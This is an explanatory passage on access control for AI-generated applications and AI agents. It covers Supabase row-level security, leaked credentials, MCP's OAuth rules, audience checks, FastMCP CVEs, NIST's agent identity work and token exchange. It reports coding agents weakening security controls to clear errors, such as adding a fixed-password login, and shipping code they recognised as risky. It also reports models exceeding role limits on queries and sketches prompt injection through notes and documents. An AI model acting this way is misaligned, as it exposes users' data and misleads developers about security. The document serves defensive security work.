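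Its more relevant finding is that 39 sites, or 3.6% of those scanned, had tables that anyone could read. But the scanner needs a public key to test a site's database rules, and it found one on only 308 sites. If it could test only those, the share is nearly 13%, close to Palmer's 10.3%.

Symbiotic, which sells security for generated code, also reports 172 sites where anyone could delete or change records. This figure is doubtful because PostgreSQL reports no error when a deletion matches no rows, including when a rule has hidden them. A successful reply therefore does not prove that a visitor could have deleted anything. Symbiotic says it changed no data, so it is unclear how it identified the sites where visitors could delete or change records.

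The academic study by Deng and colleagues is more careful and covers a wider problem. They collected 9,041 open-source applications in which Claude Code or Lovable had written at least 90% of the code, and randomly sampled 200 of those that were publicly online. AI agents audited the code, then two of the researchers checked each remaining flaw against the live site and counted it only if both judged it exploitable.

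Broken access control, meaning a missing or wrong check on who may do something, was the most common kind of flaw and affected 64% of the applications. Of the 339 flaws of this kind, 261 were in server-side code, for example an address that accepted requests without checking who sent them, so the 64% is not the share with missing row-level rules. The study used Claude Code to help audit code that Claude Code had written, but two outside researchers who audited 20 of the applications by hand found nothing that it had missed.

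More than half of the flaws came from requirements the user never stated, such as checking permissions on the server, and nothing visibly breaks when the tool leaves them out.

### Leaked credentials

A generated application with sound rules can still expose a secret key. The most cited figures come from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells software for finding such secrets. The report counts 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian scanned 1.94 billion commits, the saved sets of changes that programmers publish. It recognized keys of known services by their format and used machine learning to find other passwords. It also reprocessed the data back to 2021, so better detection alone does not explain the growth.

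To measure the effect of AI tools, GitGuardian looked at commits that name Claude Code as a co-author. Over the year, it found a leaked secret in 3.2% of them, compared with 1.5% of all commits. But from April these commits were on average about twice as long, so the rate per line of code may have been about the same. The rate also fell from a peak of 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August to 13 in December, close to the rate for people working without the tool. The yearly and monthly figures are inconsistent, since the yearly average of 32 per 1,000 cannot be higher than the peak month's 31.

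The comparison also depends on how commits are labelled, because AI-written code counts as human if someone copied it from a chat window or committed it without the co-author line. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool alone, because a developer decides what to publish. The evidence supports a higher leak rate for Claude Code in mid-2025 and no clear difference by the end of that year.

Leaked Supabase keys rose by 992% to more than 248,600. The rise shows how popular the service has become with people who build with AI, but the count does not measure the danger, because public keys, unlike service keys, are meant to be in the browser. More than 64% of the leaked credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

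For comparison, *Keys on Doormats* (2026) independently examined live websites instead of code repositories and found 1,748 working credentials on 9,804 sites, including some of the most popular on the web. The sites were not specifically AI-generated, so human developers have also long put secrets in web pages.

### An agent that holds the service key

An application with correct rules and no leaked key can still lose its protection when its owner connects an AI agent with the service key. Suppose the notes application gets an assistant, and Anna asks it what she has planned for Tuesday. The assistant writes a database query and sends it with the service key. PostgreSQL does not apply the owner rule to that query, so Ben's notes stay private only if the model limits the query to Anna's notes.

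The assistant is now a confused deputy of the kind Hardy described. It has rights that Anna lacks, and she can exploit them by asking for everyone's door codes. Ben could also put a prompt injection in a note that the assistant might read while working for Anna.

Models do not reliably keep to such limits. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tested four models that write database queries from questions, using 298 pairs of a question and a role that could access only some rows. GPT-5 violated the limits in about 2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 3%, GPT-4o-mini in 26% and DeepSeek-Coder in 50%. The researchers call this a limited feasibility study, and newer models may do better. But even 2% is a lot for an assistant that answers thousands of questions a day, and a correct database rule does not depend on the model.

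Sending Anna's own access token with the assistant's queries fixes this, because PostgreSQL then applies the same rule as it does to queries from her browser. A credential broker that only attaches the service key would hide the key from the agent, but the queries would still skip the rules. An agent that works when no user is present needs its own database account, with rules written for that account.

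Development tools make a powerful database connection the most convenient one to use. The agents in *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build whole web applications, receive Supabase tools, one of which runs any database query. Access this broad makes sense while an agent is creating tables in an empty project, but it becomes dangerous if the same connection stays in place once the application has real users.

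Many developers also store such connections in plain files. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, 2,117 of them confirmed as working. According to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*, 14% were PostgreSQL connection strings, which contain the address, account name and password for a direct connection. That account often owns the tables, and by default PostgreSQL does not apply a table's row-level rules to its owner.

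### Safe defaults

If a new table starts with row-level security on and no rules, nobody can read it with the public key. The application shows an empty page, and its developer has to add rules before anyone can use it. If the table starts out readable by anyone with the key, the application works at once and the developer may not notice that the rules are missing. The safe default makes the flaw obvious, which matters most for people who could not have found it themselves.

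Supabase turns on row-level security by default for tables created in its dashboard but not for those created with SQL, according to the designer Stanley. AI tools usually create tables with SQL, so much of the software that needs this protection doesn't get it by default.

An empty page can also lead to a bad repair. The quickest fix is a rule whose condition is `true`, which lets everyone read every row. Deng and colleagues attribute 100 of their 1,186 flaws to fixes in which the agent removed an error by weakening a security control. In one case, the agent added a login with a fixed password to get around a Supabase sign-in error.

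They also tested whether better instructions help. For each of 70 flaws, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. With the ordinary set-up, the flaw came back in 26% of runs. Telling the agent that the code should be ready for production reduced this to 11%, and giving it a set of security instructions reduced it to 12%. The most capable model did no better than the middle one, at 26%. A detailed technical prompt raised the rate to 46%, apparently because the agent followed it more literally. In about a fifth of the runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent had recognized the risk and delivered the code anyway, often with a warning.

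### A rule can exist and still be wrong

Automatic checks catch some of this. Supabase's Security Advisor reports tables without row-level rules, and the agents in *Vibe Code Bench* can call it as a tool. A platform could refuse to publish an application until these warnings are resolved, which would probably have prevented the exposure at Moltbook. But an application can have rules and still be vulnerable. Lovable's scanner also looked for rules, according to Palmer, and Linkable had them when he added his false payment record.

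No general scanner can determine which access rule is right. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) explains that access control flaws have no fixed form in the code, because whether an access is a violation depends on what the application is for. A rule that lets every signed-in user read every note is a serious flaw in a diary but correct on a shared noticeboard.

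Letting a model write the rules doesn't solve this either. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) had a model translate written policies into Rego, a language for access rules, in a single attempt. Of the policies meant to forbid something, 62.5% were wrong, and 60% of those that depended on ownership lacked the ownership condition. Such errors can pass the compiler and the style checker. The paper tested Rego rather than PostgreSQL and uses these results to argue for its own method, but a missing owner condition would expose Ben's note in the same way.

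Professional projects also have broken access control. *ABSENTIA* (2026) presents a detector for these flaws and tests it on 30 published examples from July 2025 to June 2026, several of them in widely used software such as MLflow and Wagtail. One of the projects has an estimated 999 addresses that accept requests, too many to check by hand after every change.

A second layer of protection can limit the damage from a wrong rule. Pluto Security advises withdrawing all direct table access from visitors who have not signed in. That would have blocked Palmer's second attack on Linkable, whatever the app's rules were. But an application that shows public content to these visitors needs exceptions.

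A simple test finds many of the remaining errors. The developer creates two accounts and saves a record under each, then sends requests directly to the database to try to read, change and delete every record as the first user, as the second and without signing in. The middle column of the example gives the expected results for the notes table. The attempt without signing in would have exposed Linkable's flaw. A program can repeat the test after each change, but someone first has to state who should see what, including in awkward cases such as whether Anna may still read a note that Ben shared with her before he left the team.

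## The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules

Row-level security protects the records in one database, but an AI agent may use dozens of services, each with its own sign-in page and permissions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives these services a common way to connect to AI applications. A company that supports it runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools such as "search files" or "create invoice" to any compatible application. Since March 2025 the protocol has included rules for how an application gets permission to use a server.

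The rules are based on OAuth. The AI application, such as Claude Desktop or Cursor, is the OAuth client. The MCP server is the protected resource, which accepts tokens and returns data. An authorization server signs the user in, asks for their consent and issues the tokens. The operator of the MCP server may also run the authorization server, or leave this work to an existing sign-on service.

The vendor of an ordinary calendar assistant registers with the calendar provider in advance, but an MCP user can enter the address of a server whose operator has never dealt with the assistant's vendor. The assistant then has to find out who issues tokens for that server, relying on information from a party its vendor doesn't know.

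### One connection under the July 2026 rules

Suppose an employee wants her assistant to summarize a contract on her company's file server, which is an MCP server. Under the current rules, in the 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* page, the connection works as follows.

1. The assistant sends the file server a request without a token. The server refuses with status 401, which means that it needs a valid token. The refusal points to a metadata document and usually names a scope, here `files:read`.
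2. The assistant fetches the document, which names the authorization server for this file server. It then fetches the authorization server's description of itself, which lists its addresses and the safeguards it supports.
3. The assistant identifies itself, preferably with a client ID metadata document. This is a short public file on its vendor's website that gives the application's name and the addresses to which users may return after signing in.
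4. The assistant generates a random secret and opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. Its request contains a fingerprint of the secret, the scope, and the address of the file server for which it wants a token.
5. She signs in and approves. The authorization server sends her browser back with a code that works once and, in most cases, with its own name.
6. The assistant compares that name with the authorization server it chose in step 2 and stops if they differ. Otherwise it sends the code, the secret and the file server's address to the authorization server, which checks the secret against the fingerprint and issues an access token.
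7. The assistant repeats its request with the token. The file server makes the usual checks, including whether the token is meant for this server, and then does what the assistant asked.

The random secret is a safeguard called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). Many MCP clients run on the user's own computer, and anyone who downloads such a program could extract a permanent secret built into it. PKCE uses a new secret for each sign-in instead, so someone who intercepts the code on its way back to the assistant can't exchange it for a token. If the authorization server does not list PKCE among its safeguards, the client must refuse to continue.

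During discovery in step 2, the assistant fetches web addresses that the MCP server supplies. A malicious server can supply an address inside the network where the assistant runs, so that the assistant sends the attacker's request from behind the firewall. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the example of an internal address where cloud providers supply credentials to their customers' machines. It recommends that vendors who run assistants on servers block private addresses and check every redirect.

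### A request for more permission

The employee now asks the assistant to correct a date in the contract. The assistant's token covers only reading, so the file server refuses with status 403, which means the token is valid but not sufficient. The response includes the missing scope, `files:write`. The assistant adds this to the scopes it requested earlier and sends her back to the authorization server to approve the whole set. Then it retries the correction with the new token. It should give up after a few failures.

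This lets an assistant start with few permissions and ask for others only when it needs them. But permissions only ever grow under this procedure. If she goes on to share the file and delete an old draft, her assistant's token develops like this:

| What she asks for | Scope the server names | Scopes in the new token |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the contract | `files:read` | read |
| A corrected date | `files:write` | read, write |
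| A copy for the supplier | `files:share` | read, write, share |
| An old draft deleted | `files:delete` | read, write, share, delete |

The next document the assistant summarizes could contain a prompt injection, and the assistant would be holding a token that permits sharing and deleting, although it needs neither permission to write a summary. If the authorization server has issued a refresh token, the assistant can renew these permissions after the user closes the conversation.

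When an assistant that can read files needs permission to write, the protocol recommends that its new token cover both. A token that covered only writing would prevent the assistant from reading the next file until the user approved reading again. The November 2025 version advised servers to name the existing scopes along with the new one when refusing a request. The July 2026 version leaves combining the scopes to the client, so servers don't have to remember what each client already has. Because this is a recommendation, a cautious vendor could keep a separate narrow token for each operation. The user would then see more consent pages, unless the authorization server remembered earlier answers.

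The first request can also be too broad. If the server's refusal doesn't specify a scope, the client should ask for every scope the server lists. The maintainers argue that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs and that the user can decide on the consent page. But users can choose badly, as the choice of "Allow All" at Vercel shows. The rules therefore depend on servers listing only basic scopes, and the security guidance includes publishing all possible scopes among common mistakes.

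### Changes from March 2025 to July 2026

The original November 2024 version of MCP did not require authentication for remote servers, because developers mainly used the protocol to connect programs on one computer. Each later version fixed specific weaknesses.

| Version | Main changes to authorization | Weakness they address |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for remote servers, with PKCE for all clients | No common way to sign in; stolen codes |
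| June 2025 | Separate authorization server; tokens for one named server; ban on token passthrough | Reuse of one server's token at another |
| November 2025 | Client ID metadata documents preferred to open registration; server names the scopes it needs | Anonymous applications; requests for too many scopes |
| July 2026 | Check of the authorization server's name; separate client credentials for each authorization server; open registration deprecated | Codes and credentials sent to the wrong authorization server |

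The March 2025 version required a lot of work from the makers of MCP servers. Logto, a company that sells sign-in software, lists four interfaces that a server had to provide, including one for issuing tokens and one for registering applications. If users signed in through an outside provider, the MCP server was both that provider's client and its own authorization server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In June the maintainers moved sign-in and token issuing to a dedicated authorization server. Parecki (2025), a co-author of the standard behind the metadata document in step 2, credits the change to people who wanted MCP to work with existing OAuth systems.

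The March version used open registration, officially called dynamic client registration, to connect clients and servers with no prior connection. Any program could send an authorization server its name and return address and immediately receive an identifier, so an attacker could register under a familiar name with their own return address. With a client ID metadata document, the attacker can't add an address to another company's file. The July 2026 version deprecates open registration but does not remove it. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), deprecated features stay for at least twelve months, so open registration will remain in the protocol until at least July 2027.

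Under the July version, the assistant checks the authorization server's name to defend against a mix-up attack. An assistant deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one of them may try to get the assistant to send it a code issued by an honest server. PKCE does not prevent this, because the assistant sends the PKCE secret along with the code. Comparing names reveals the mix-up only if the honest server includes its name in its response, which the rules recommend but do not require. The maintainers expect to make this mandatory in a later version.

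The same version removed the protocol's sessions, mainly to make large deployments easier to run. A server that needs to remember something between requests, such as a shopping cart, now gives the client an identifier to send back each time. The server must not treat this identifier as proof of identity. A server that opens any cart whose identifier it receives, without checking who owns the cart, has the same flaw as a database without an owner rule.

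### How the audience check stops a reused token

Token passthrough covers two related faults, in which an MCP server either accepts a valid token meant for another service or forwards its client's token to a further service. Suppose the employee also connects her assistant to an outside travel-booking server, and both it and the file server use her company's sign-on service as their authorization server. The travel server receives a token each time the assistant contacts it. Its operator, or an intruder there, could copy the token and send it to the file server.

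| Check at the file server | Result for the travel token |
|---|---|
| Did the sign-on service issue it? | Yes |
| Is it still valid? | Yes |
| Does its scope cover reading? | Yes, if both servers use a scope called `read` |
| Is it for the file server? | No, it is for the travel server |

Without the last check, the file server would return the employee's files to the travel company. The check requires the server to refuse the token, which greatly limits the damage a dishonest or hacked MCP server can do, because its tokens don't work elsewhere.

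The file server can confirm that a token was meant for it only if the client names that server when requesting the token and the authorization server writes the name into the token. The Model Context Protocol's rules require clients to send the name in every case, but the protection exists only where the authorization server supports it, according to the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

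The OAuth proxy in FastMCP, an open-source toolkit for building MCP servers, lets a server sign users in through a provider such as GitHub. It wrote the same fixed address into every token, whichever server the client had named. An attacker could therefore set up a malicious MCP server and name an honest server's proxy as its authorization server. When a victim connected to the malicious server, that server received a token that the honest server also accepted. GitHub's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026) confirms the flaw, CVE-2025-69196, with a working demonstration but describes no real attack. Version 2.14.2 fixed it.

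Ratings of the vulnerability's severity differ. The text of GitHub's advisory rates it medium because the consent page showed the legitimate server's name, which an attentive victim might have noticed. The same advisory is labeled "high", and OSV's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026) gives 7.4 out of 10 (high) under a newer scoring system. GitLab's *CVE-2025-69196* (2026) gives 6.8 (medium) under an older one. The consent page is a weak safeguard here because the user expects a request for access and may well not compare the names.

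### Why a further service needs a separate token

Many MCP servers don't hold the data they serve. If the company's file server keeps its files with a storage provider, it has to call that provider for every request. The simplest program would forward the assistant's token to the provider, which works if the provider also accepts it. MCP has explicitly forbidden this since June 2025, as the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) explain.

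Forwarding tokens undermines the file server's controls. If the server limits each user to 100 files an hour, an assistant whose token also works at the storage provider can bypass the limit and download everything directly from the provider. The provider's log may show the wrong program as the source of the requests, which makes an investigation harder. Anyone who steals the token at one of the two services can also use it at the other.

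Under the rules, the file server instead acts as an OAuth client of the storage provider and gets its own token from the provider's authorization server. This token can have narrower scopes, and the assistant never receives it. The audience check works at both steps because each token is issued for one service.

The separate token creates a risk that the specification does not cover. The file server now has to store a token for each user who connects, as Drift did for its customers, and an intruder there can steal them all. In a test of 119 MCP servers, described below, 81 connected to a further service in this way. One alternative is token exchange, in which the server swaps each token it receives for a new one that works with the next service. The server then doesn't need to store users' tokens permanently, although an intruder can still misuse the ones passing through.

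According to Glama's *ADR-005*, a copy of the design document for an MCP server for Nextcloud, a file-sharing system, the developers replaced two components that did not check tokens properly and removed every path that passed tokens through. By default, their design uses one token that names both the MCP server and Nextcloud as its audiences, and token exchange is optional. The shared token passes the audience check at each service, but a thief who takes it from one can still use it at the other, which the rule against forwarding is partly meant to prevent.

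An MCP server between two services can also become a confused deputy. Such a server often uses a single client identifier at the provider behind it for every assistant. After the employee has approved it once, the provider may record her approval in her browser and skip the consent page next time. An attacker can then register their own application with the MCP server and send her a link. If she clicks it, she sees no consent page, and the attacker receives a code for access to her data. The MCP server must therefore get her consent for each new application and show her its name, the scopes and the return address.

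FastMCP had this flaw too. Its proxy did not properly check the user's consent when GitHub sent back a code, and GitHub skips its consent page for applications the user has already approved. OSV's *CVE-2026-27124* records a fix in version 3.2.0. Both FastMCP flaws were in shared code, so they exposed many developers who had followed the instructions. Those developers could fix their servers by upgrading FastMCP, without changing their own programs.

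### What researchers found on deployed servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), led from Fudan University, examined publicly discoverable MCP servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They found 28,715 candidates through two search engines that index internet-connected machines, and 7,973 of these responded as MCP servers. The researchers checked 100 of the 7,973 by hand and found that one was not an MCP server.

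| How the server checks its users | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

MCP's rules permit the open servers in the first row of the table, because authorization is optional, even for remote servers. Leaving it out makes sense for a server that offers public information, such as a weather forecast. Zhou and colleagues inspected a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. They don't report the sample's size. One server was a company's internal customer database, which its operators had put online without any sign-in. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, telephone numbers and street addresses. The researchers reported the exposure, which is now listed as CVE-2025-61510.

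The search engines miss servers behind firewalls, so the 40.55% figure is weak evidence about companies' internal servers. It may also overstate the danger, because many of the open servers were experiments. Even so, the customer database shows that a server its operators consider internal can end up online, and a protocol that allows servers without authentication can't prevent this.

In the second part of the study, the researchers tested sign-in on 119 OAuth servers. Using their own accounts, they connected with Microsoft's code editor VS Code, recorded the traffic, changed individual requests and confirmed each flaw by hand. They found 325 flaws in all, with at least one on every server.

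| Flaw | Servers affected (of 119) |
|---|---|
| Registers any application with any return address | 114 (95.8%) |
| Lets a client omit PKCE or use a weak form of it | 81 (68.1%) |
| Does not show the user where the code will go | 72 (60.5%) |
| Accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |
| Accepts an application identifier that nobody registered | 12 (10.1%) |
| Uses PKCE towards the client but not towards the service behind it | 12 (10.1%) |
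| Lets a client use the same code twice | 6 (5.0%) |

The finding that every tested server had a flaw is less serious than it sounds. The team tested only servers with open registration, because other servers need manual registration one at a time. It started from 1,118 such servers and dropped most of them, including 316 with strict corporate access controls, which are probably among the safer ones. The most common flaw in this sample is close to the normal behaviour of open registration. Of all the OAuth servers, 46% had open registration, so the 95.8% figure does not apply to OAuth servers in general. An attacker also still has to get a victim to click a link and approve a request.

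Older OAuth services are not much better. Zhou and colleagues cite a test by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen (2022), in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attackers could weaken PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it. The rate among the MCP servers was higher, at 68.1%, though the samples differ. Weaknesses in PKCE also matter more for MCP because many MCP clients have no permanent secret as a second protection.

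The researchers obtained nine CVE numbers for the flaws, seven of them for open registration. One of the seven was in a server that gives AI coding tools access to an application's error reports. An attacker could register there, send a developer a link and, once she approved, take over her connection. Another server, which can edit and delete documents in a company's workspace, accepted an attacker's return address and did not require PKCE. Either flaw alone would have been harder to exploit, but together they let an attacker turn a stolen code into a token.

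Client ID metadata documents would remove most of the registration flaws, and the researchers recommend them. But an application on the user's own computer receives the authorization code at a local address, and the document can't prove which program is listening there. An attacker's program can present a well-known application's document, and the consent page will then show that application's name. The rules require authorization servers to display the return address and recommend an extra warning when it is local. The researchers found 72 servers that did not display the address.

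The study's nine types of flaw do not include a missing audience check, so it can't show how many servers accept tokens meant for others. The FastMCP case is better evidence that servers do not always follow the June 2025 rule. The study also came out in May 2026, before the July version.

### Local servers and individual records

MCP's authorization rules do not cover local servers, which the AI application starts as programs on the same computer and talks to directly. Under the specification, these servers should take their credentials from the environment, usually from variables the user has set in a configuration file. The exemption exists because the application and the server run under the same user account and no stranger can send requests over the connection. But the credential is often an ordinary API key without a consent page, an expiry date or an audience. GitGuardian has found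 such keys in public MCP configuration files.

A local server is also a program with the same rights as the AI application that starts it. If it is malicious, it needs no token to read the user's documents or search the disk for keys, as the PocketOS agent did. The rules require an application that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command and ask for approval. They only recommend running the servers in a restricted environment.

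Even a remote server that follows every rule usually grants access to whole categories of data. A scope such as `files:read` covers every file the employee may open. MCP lets each server name its scopes and decide how broad they are, and a server may choose the scope according to the request, so a scope for a single folder is possible. The employee would then have to approve each new folder, and general-purpose clients could not know in advance which scopes to request.

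The file server must therefore check each file against the employee's own rights, just as the row-level rule checks each note against its owner. The security guidance lists relying on a token's scopes alone as a mistake. But the per-file check only protects her colleagues' files from her. It would not stop an attack like EchoLeak, because the misled assistant would request files she is allowed to read.

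## Giving an agent its own identity

When the employee's assistant connects to the file server under MCP's rules, it presents an identifier for the product, which is the same for all of the vendor's customers. An administrator therefore cannot use it to give one agent fewer rights than another or to find out later which agent did what. For this reason, standards bodies and identity vendors want each agent to be a separate principal with its own credential and permissions.

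### NIST's concept paper

The US government's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, builds example security systems from commercial products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project in the centre's laboratories to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to AI agents. It suggests demonstrating three uses: agents that help staff with everyday work such as calendars and policy documents, agents that analyse security data and act on it, and agents that write and deploy software. Access systems would tell agents from people, link each agent to the user it works for, log its actions and track where its prompts and data came from.

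| Standard | What it would contribute |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Connections between agents and tools |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Tokens that carry limited rights |
| OpenID Connect | Proof of who signed in, built on OAuth |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Cryptographic identities for running programs |
| SCIM | Automatic creation, updating and removal of accounts across services |
| Next Generation Access Control | Detailed access rules based on attributes of users and objects |

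The project would at first cover only agents inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside parties and systems that only retrieve text and answer from it. Leaving out those retrieval systems would exclude much of what Copilot did in EchoLeak.

Much of the paper consists of questions to industry. NIST asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or exist only for one task, and how to apply least privilege to a program whose actions nobody can fully predict. It also asks about aggregation, because an agent may combine records that a user is allowed to see individually into a summary that she should not see. Another question is how to limit the damage after a successful prompt injection.

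Comments closed on 2 April. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* announces a summary of them and invites further comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI.)

NIST has drawn on the responses in two blog posts. *Back to the Future*, published on 27 August, describes old mistakes that companies are repeating with agents, such as sharing passwords with them, giving them long-lived keys and running them under an employee's local account. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as an accountable identity that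 an investigator can trace to whoever launched it. An agent should have minimal, temporary and revocable access, and must not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST concedes that current standards and products do not fully meet every principle. It has yet to publish the detailed guide, which will include working examples from the laboratory.

### Two log entries

Suppose Maya, who works in purchasing, asks her AI assistant to compare a supplier's invoice with the contract. The assistant opens the contract on the company's file server, which logs the access.

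| Field | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:02:14 | 10:02:14 |
| User | maya | maya |
| Acting agent | (empty) | assistant-17 |
| Action | read supplier-contract | read supplier-contract |

If a prompt injection later leads the assistant to delete the contract, the log on the left will record Maya as the one who deleted it. She can't prove otherwise, and an investigator can't separate the files she opened that morning from those the assistant opened. With the log on the right, the investigator can list everything assistant-17 did, for Maya or anyone else.

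*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) calls for delegation to replace impersonation. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which publishes the OpenID Connect standard. Many OAuth tokens already contain an identifier for the application, so the two approaches are not always as distinct as in the table. But that identifier usually names the product, and South considers it too uninformative to identify an agent.

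*AI Identity* cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as independent principals, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. Delegation is also unavailable if an agent never requests its own token, as when a browser agent uses its user's session. NIST expects this problem to last longest among consumers, because a company can't control which agent a customer uses and may not notice that the customer has given the agent a password.

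### Token exchange step by step

An MCP server can use token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693, to swap a token for one that works at the next service. Token exchange can also produce a token that names both the person and the agent. In Maya's case it works as follows.

1. Maya signs in to the assistant, which receives an access token that names her. In the exchange, this is the subject token.
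2. The assistant obtains a credential that proves which agent it is. This is the actor token.
3. The assistant sends both to the company's authorization server and asks for a token for the file server with the scope `files:read`.
4. The authorization server verifies the two tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Maya. The standard leaves the decision to the company's policy, although Maya's token can list who may act for her.
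5. The authorization server issues a new token that names both of them.
6. The assistant presents the new token to the file server, which makes the usual checks and can now log both names.

Without its signature and a few technical fields, the new token might read:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-sign-on",
  "aud": "file-server",
  "sub": "maya",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "exp": 1793095500,
  "act": { "sub": "assistant-17" }
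}
```

The `iss` field gives the issuer, and `aud` gives the audience. Maya is the subject (`sub`), and the assistant is the actor (`act`). The `exp` field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:05 UTC on 27 October 2026.

The assistant now passes part of the work to a second agent that specializes in invoices. It uses another exchange to get a token whose audience is the invoice agent, and sends it along with the request. The invoice agent presents that token as its subject token, adds its own credential and asks for access to the invoice system. It receives:

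```json
{
  "iss": "company-sign-on",
  "aud": "invoice-system",
  "sub": "maya",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "exp": 1793095440,
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent-4",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant-17" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` names the agent making the request, and the inner one names the agent that delegated to it. Maya remains the subject throughout, so the invoice system can log the whole chain of delegation.

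Under RFC 8693, the invoice system may consider the current actor in the chain when it decides whether to allow the request, but not the earlier actors, which are listed for information only. To bar any request that passed through assistant-17, the company's authorization server has to refuse the token exchange. The standard also does not require the server to narrow the scope at each step.

Token exchange also doesn't always produce delegation. The actor token is optional, and if the assistant leaves it out, the server can issue a token that names only Maya. A vendor may therefore truthfully advertise support for RFC 8693 while its agents still impersonate their users.

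### Effective rights as an intersection

A token that names two principals raises the question of whose rights count. The safest rule is that the agent may do only what the user may do, what the company lets this agent do for anyone, and what the present task needs. If U is the set of the user's rights, A the agent's ceiling and T the task's grant, the agent's effective rights are

E = U ∩ A ∩ T

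that is, the permissions that appear in all three sets. Suppose the rights in Maya's case are these.

| Permission | Maya's rights | Agent's ceiling | Task's grant | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read contracts | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Read invoices | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Edit contracts | yes | yes | no | no |
| Share files outside the company | yes | no | yes | no |
| Approve payments | no | yes | yes | no |
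| Delete files | yes | no | no | no |

Maya has five of the six permissions, the agent's ceiling and the task's grant have four each, and the assistant ends up with two. The task's grant is too broad, because comparing two documents requires neither sending files to outsiders nor approving payments, but the other two sets each block one of these. Without the task's grant the assistant could edit contracts, without the ceiling it could send files to outsiders, and without the limit of Maya's rights it could approve payments, which the company lets it do only for the finance department.

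When the assistant delegates to the invoice agent, the company gives the invoice agent only the rights included in all three of the assistant's effective rights, the invoice agent's ceiling and its grant. If the ceiling covers reading invoices and approving payments, but the grant covers only reading invoices, the invoice agent can only read invoices. Each delegation can therefore reduce rights but never add to them. The authorization server must calculate this at each exchange, because the service at the end of the chain receives only the result.

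Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose checking permissions at each request instead. They object that a token's contents are fixed once it is issued, while an agent's circumstances change. In their design, the service consults a graph of current delegations, which can carry conditions. For example, an email agent may be allowed to read a mailbox only from inside the company's network. Both the agent's limits and the company's existing access rules must permit an action. The service then depends on the graph being available and correct at every request.

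The rule needs a fourth set when other people see the agent's answers, as with Channel Agent in Teams. South gives the similar case of a finance director whose agent could disclose salaries in a group channel. Intersecting the rights of everyone in the channel would prevent this, but South finds no standard method for it. In a large channel, the agent might also be allowed to read almost nothing.

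### Workload identity with SPIFFE

Token exchange assumes that the assistant can prove which agent it is. A stored API key is poor proof, since anyone can copy it. Workload identity avoids the stored secret by having the infrastructure identify a running program from its properties. The best-known standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and SPIRE is the software that implements it. The invoice agent would get its identity like this:

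1. An administrator registers the agent's name together with the properties its program must have, such as the machines it runs on, its service account and the software image it was started from.
2. The program starts and asks a SPIRE component on the same machine for an identity. It does not have to present a password or key.
3. The component asks the operating system or the cluster's management software what kind of program is calling, and compares the answer with the registration.
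4. If they match, the program receives a short-lived certificate or signed token with its name, which SPIRE renews automatically.

An agent in this arrangement has no permanent key to leave in a file, and a copied certificate soon expires.

The method works well where one company runs the machines. Two companies can exchange the public keys that verify each other's certificates, but neither can see how carefully the other checks its programs, so South doubts that SPIFFE is enough for agents that work across companies. *AI Identity* adds that workload identity authenticates the container a program runs in, not its content. SPIRE would issue the invoice agent the same certificate before and after a prompt injection.

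### How an employer vouches for an agent

Maya's assistant also needs access to her company's wiki, which another vendor hosts. With ordinary OAuth, she would approve the connection herself, as the Vercel employee did with Context.ai. Her employer's identity provider, which signs her in to both applications, would have a record of the two sign-ins but not of the connection between them.

Under the identity assertion grant, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the identity provider mediates access between applications. Okta promotes the grant as Cross App Access.

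1. Maya signs in to the assistant through her employer's identity provider, and the assistant receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant sends this statement to the identity provider by token exchange and asks for access to the wiki.
3. The identity provider looks up whether the employer's administrators allow this assistant to use the wiki for Maya, and with which scopes. If they do, it issues a short-lived signed assertion addressed to the wiki's authorization server.
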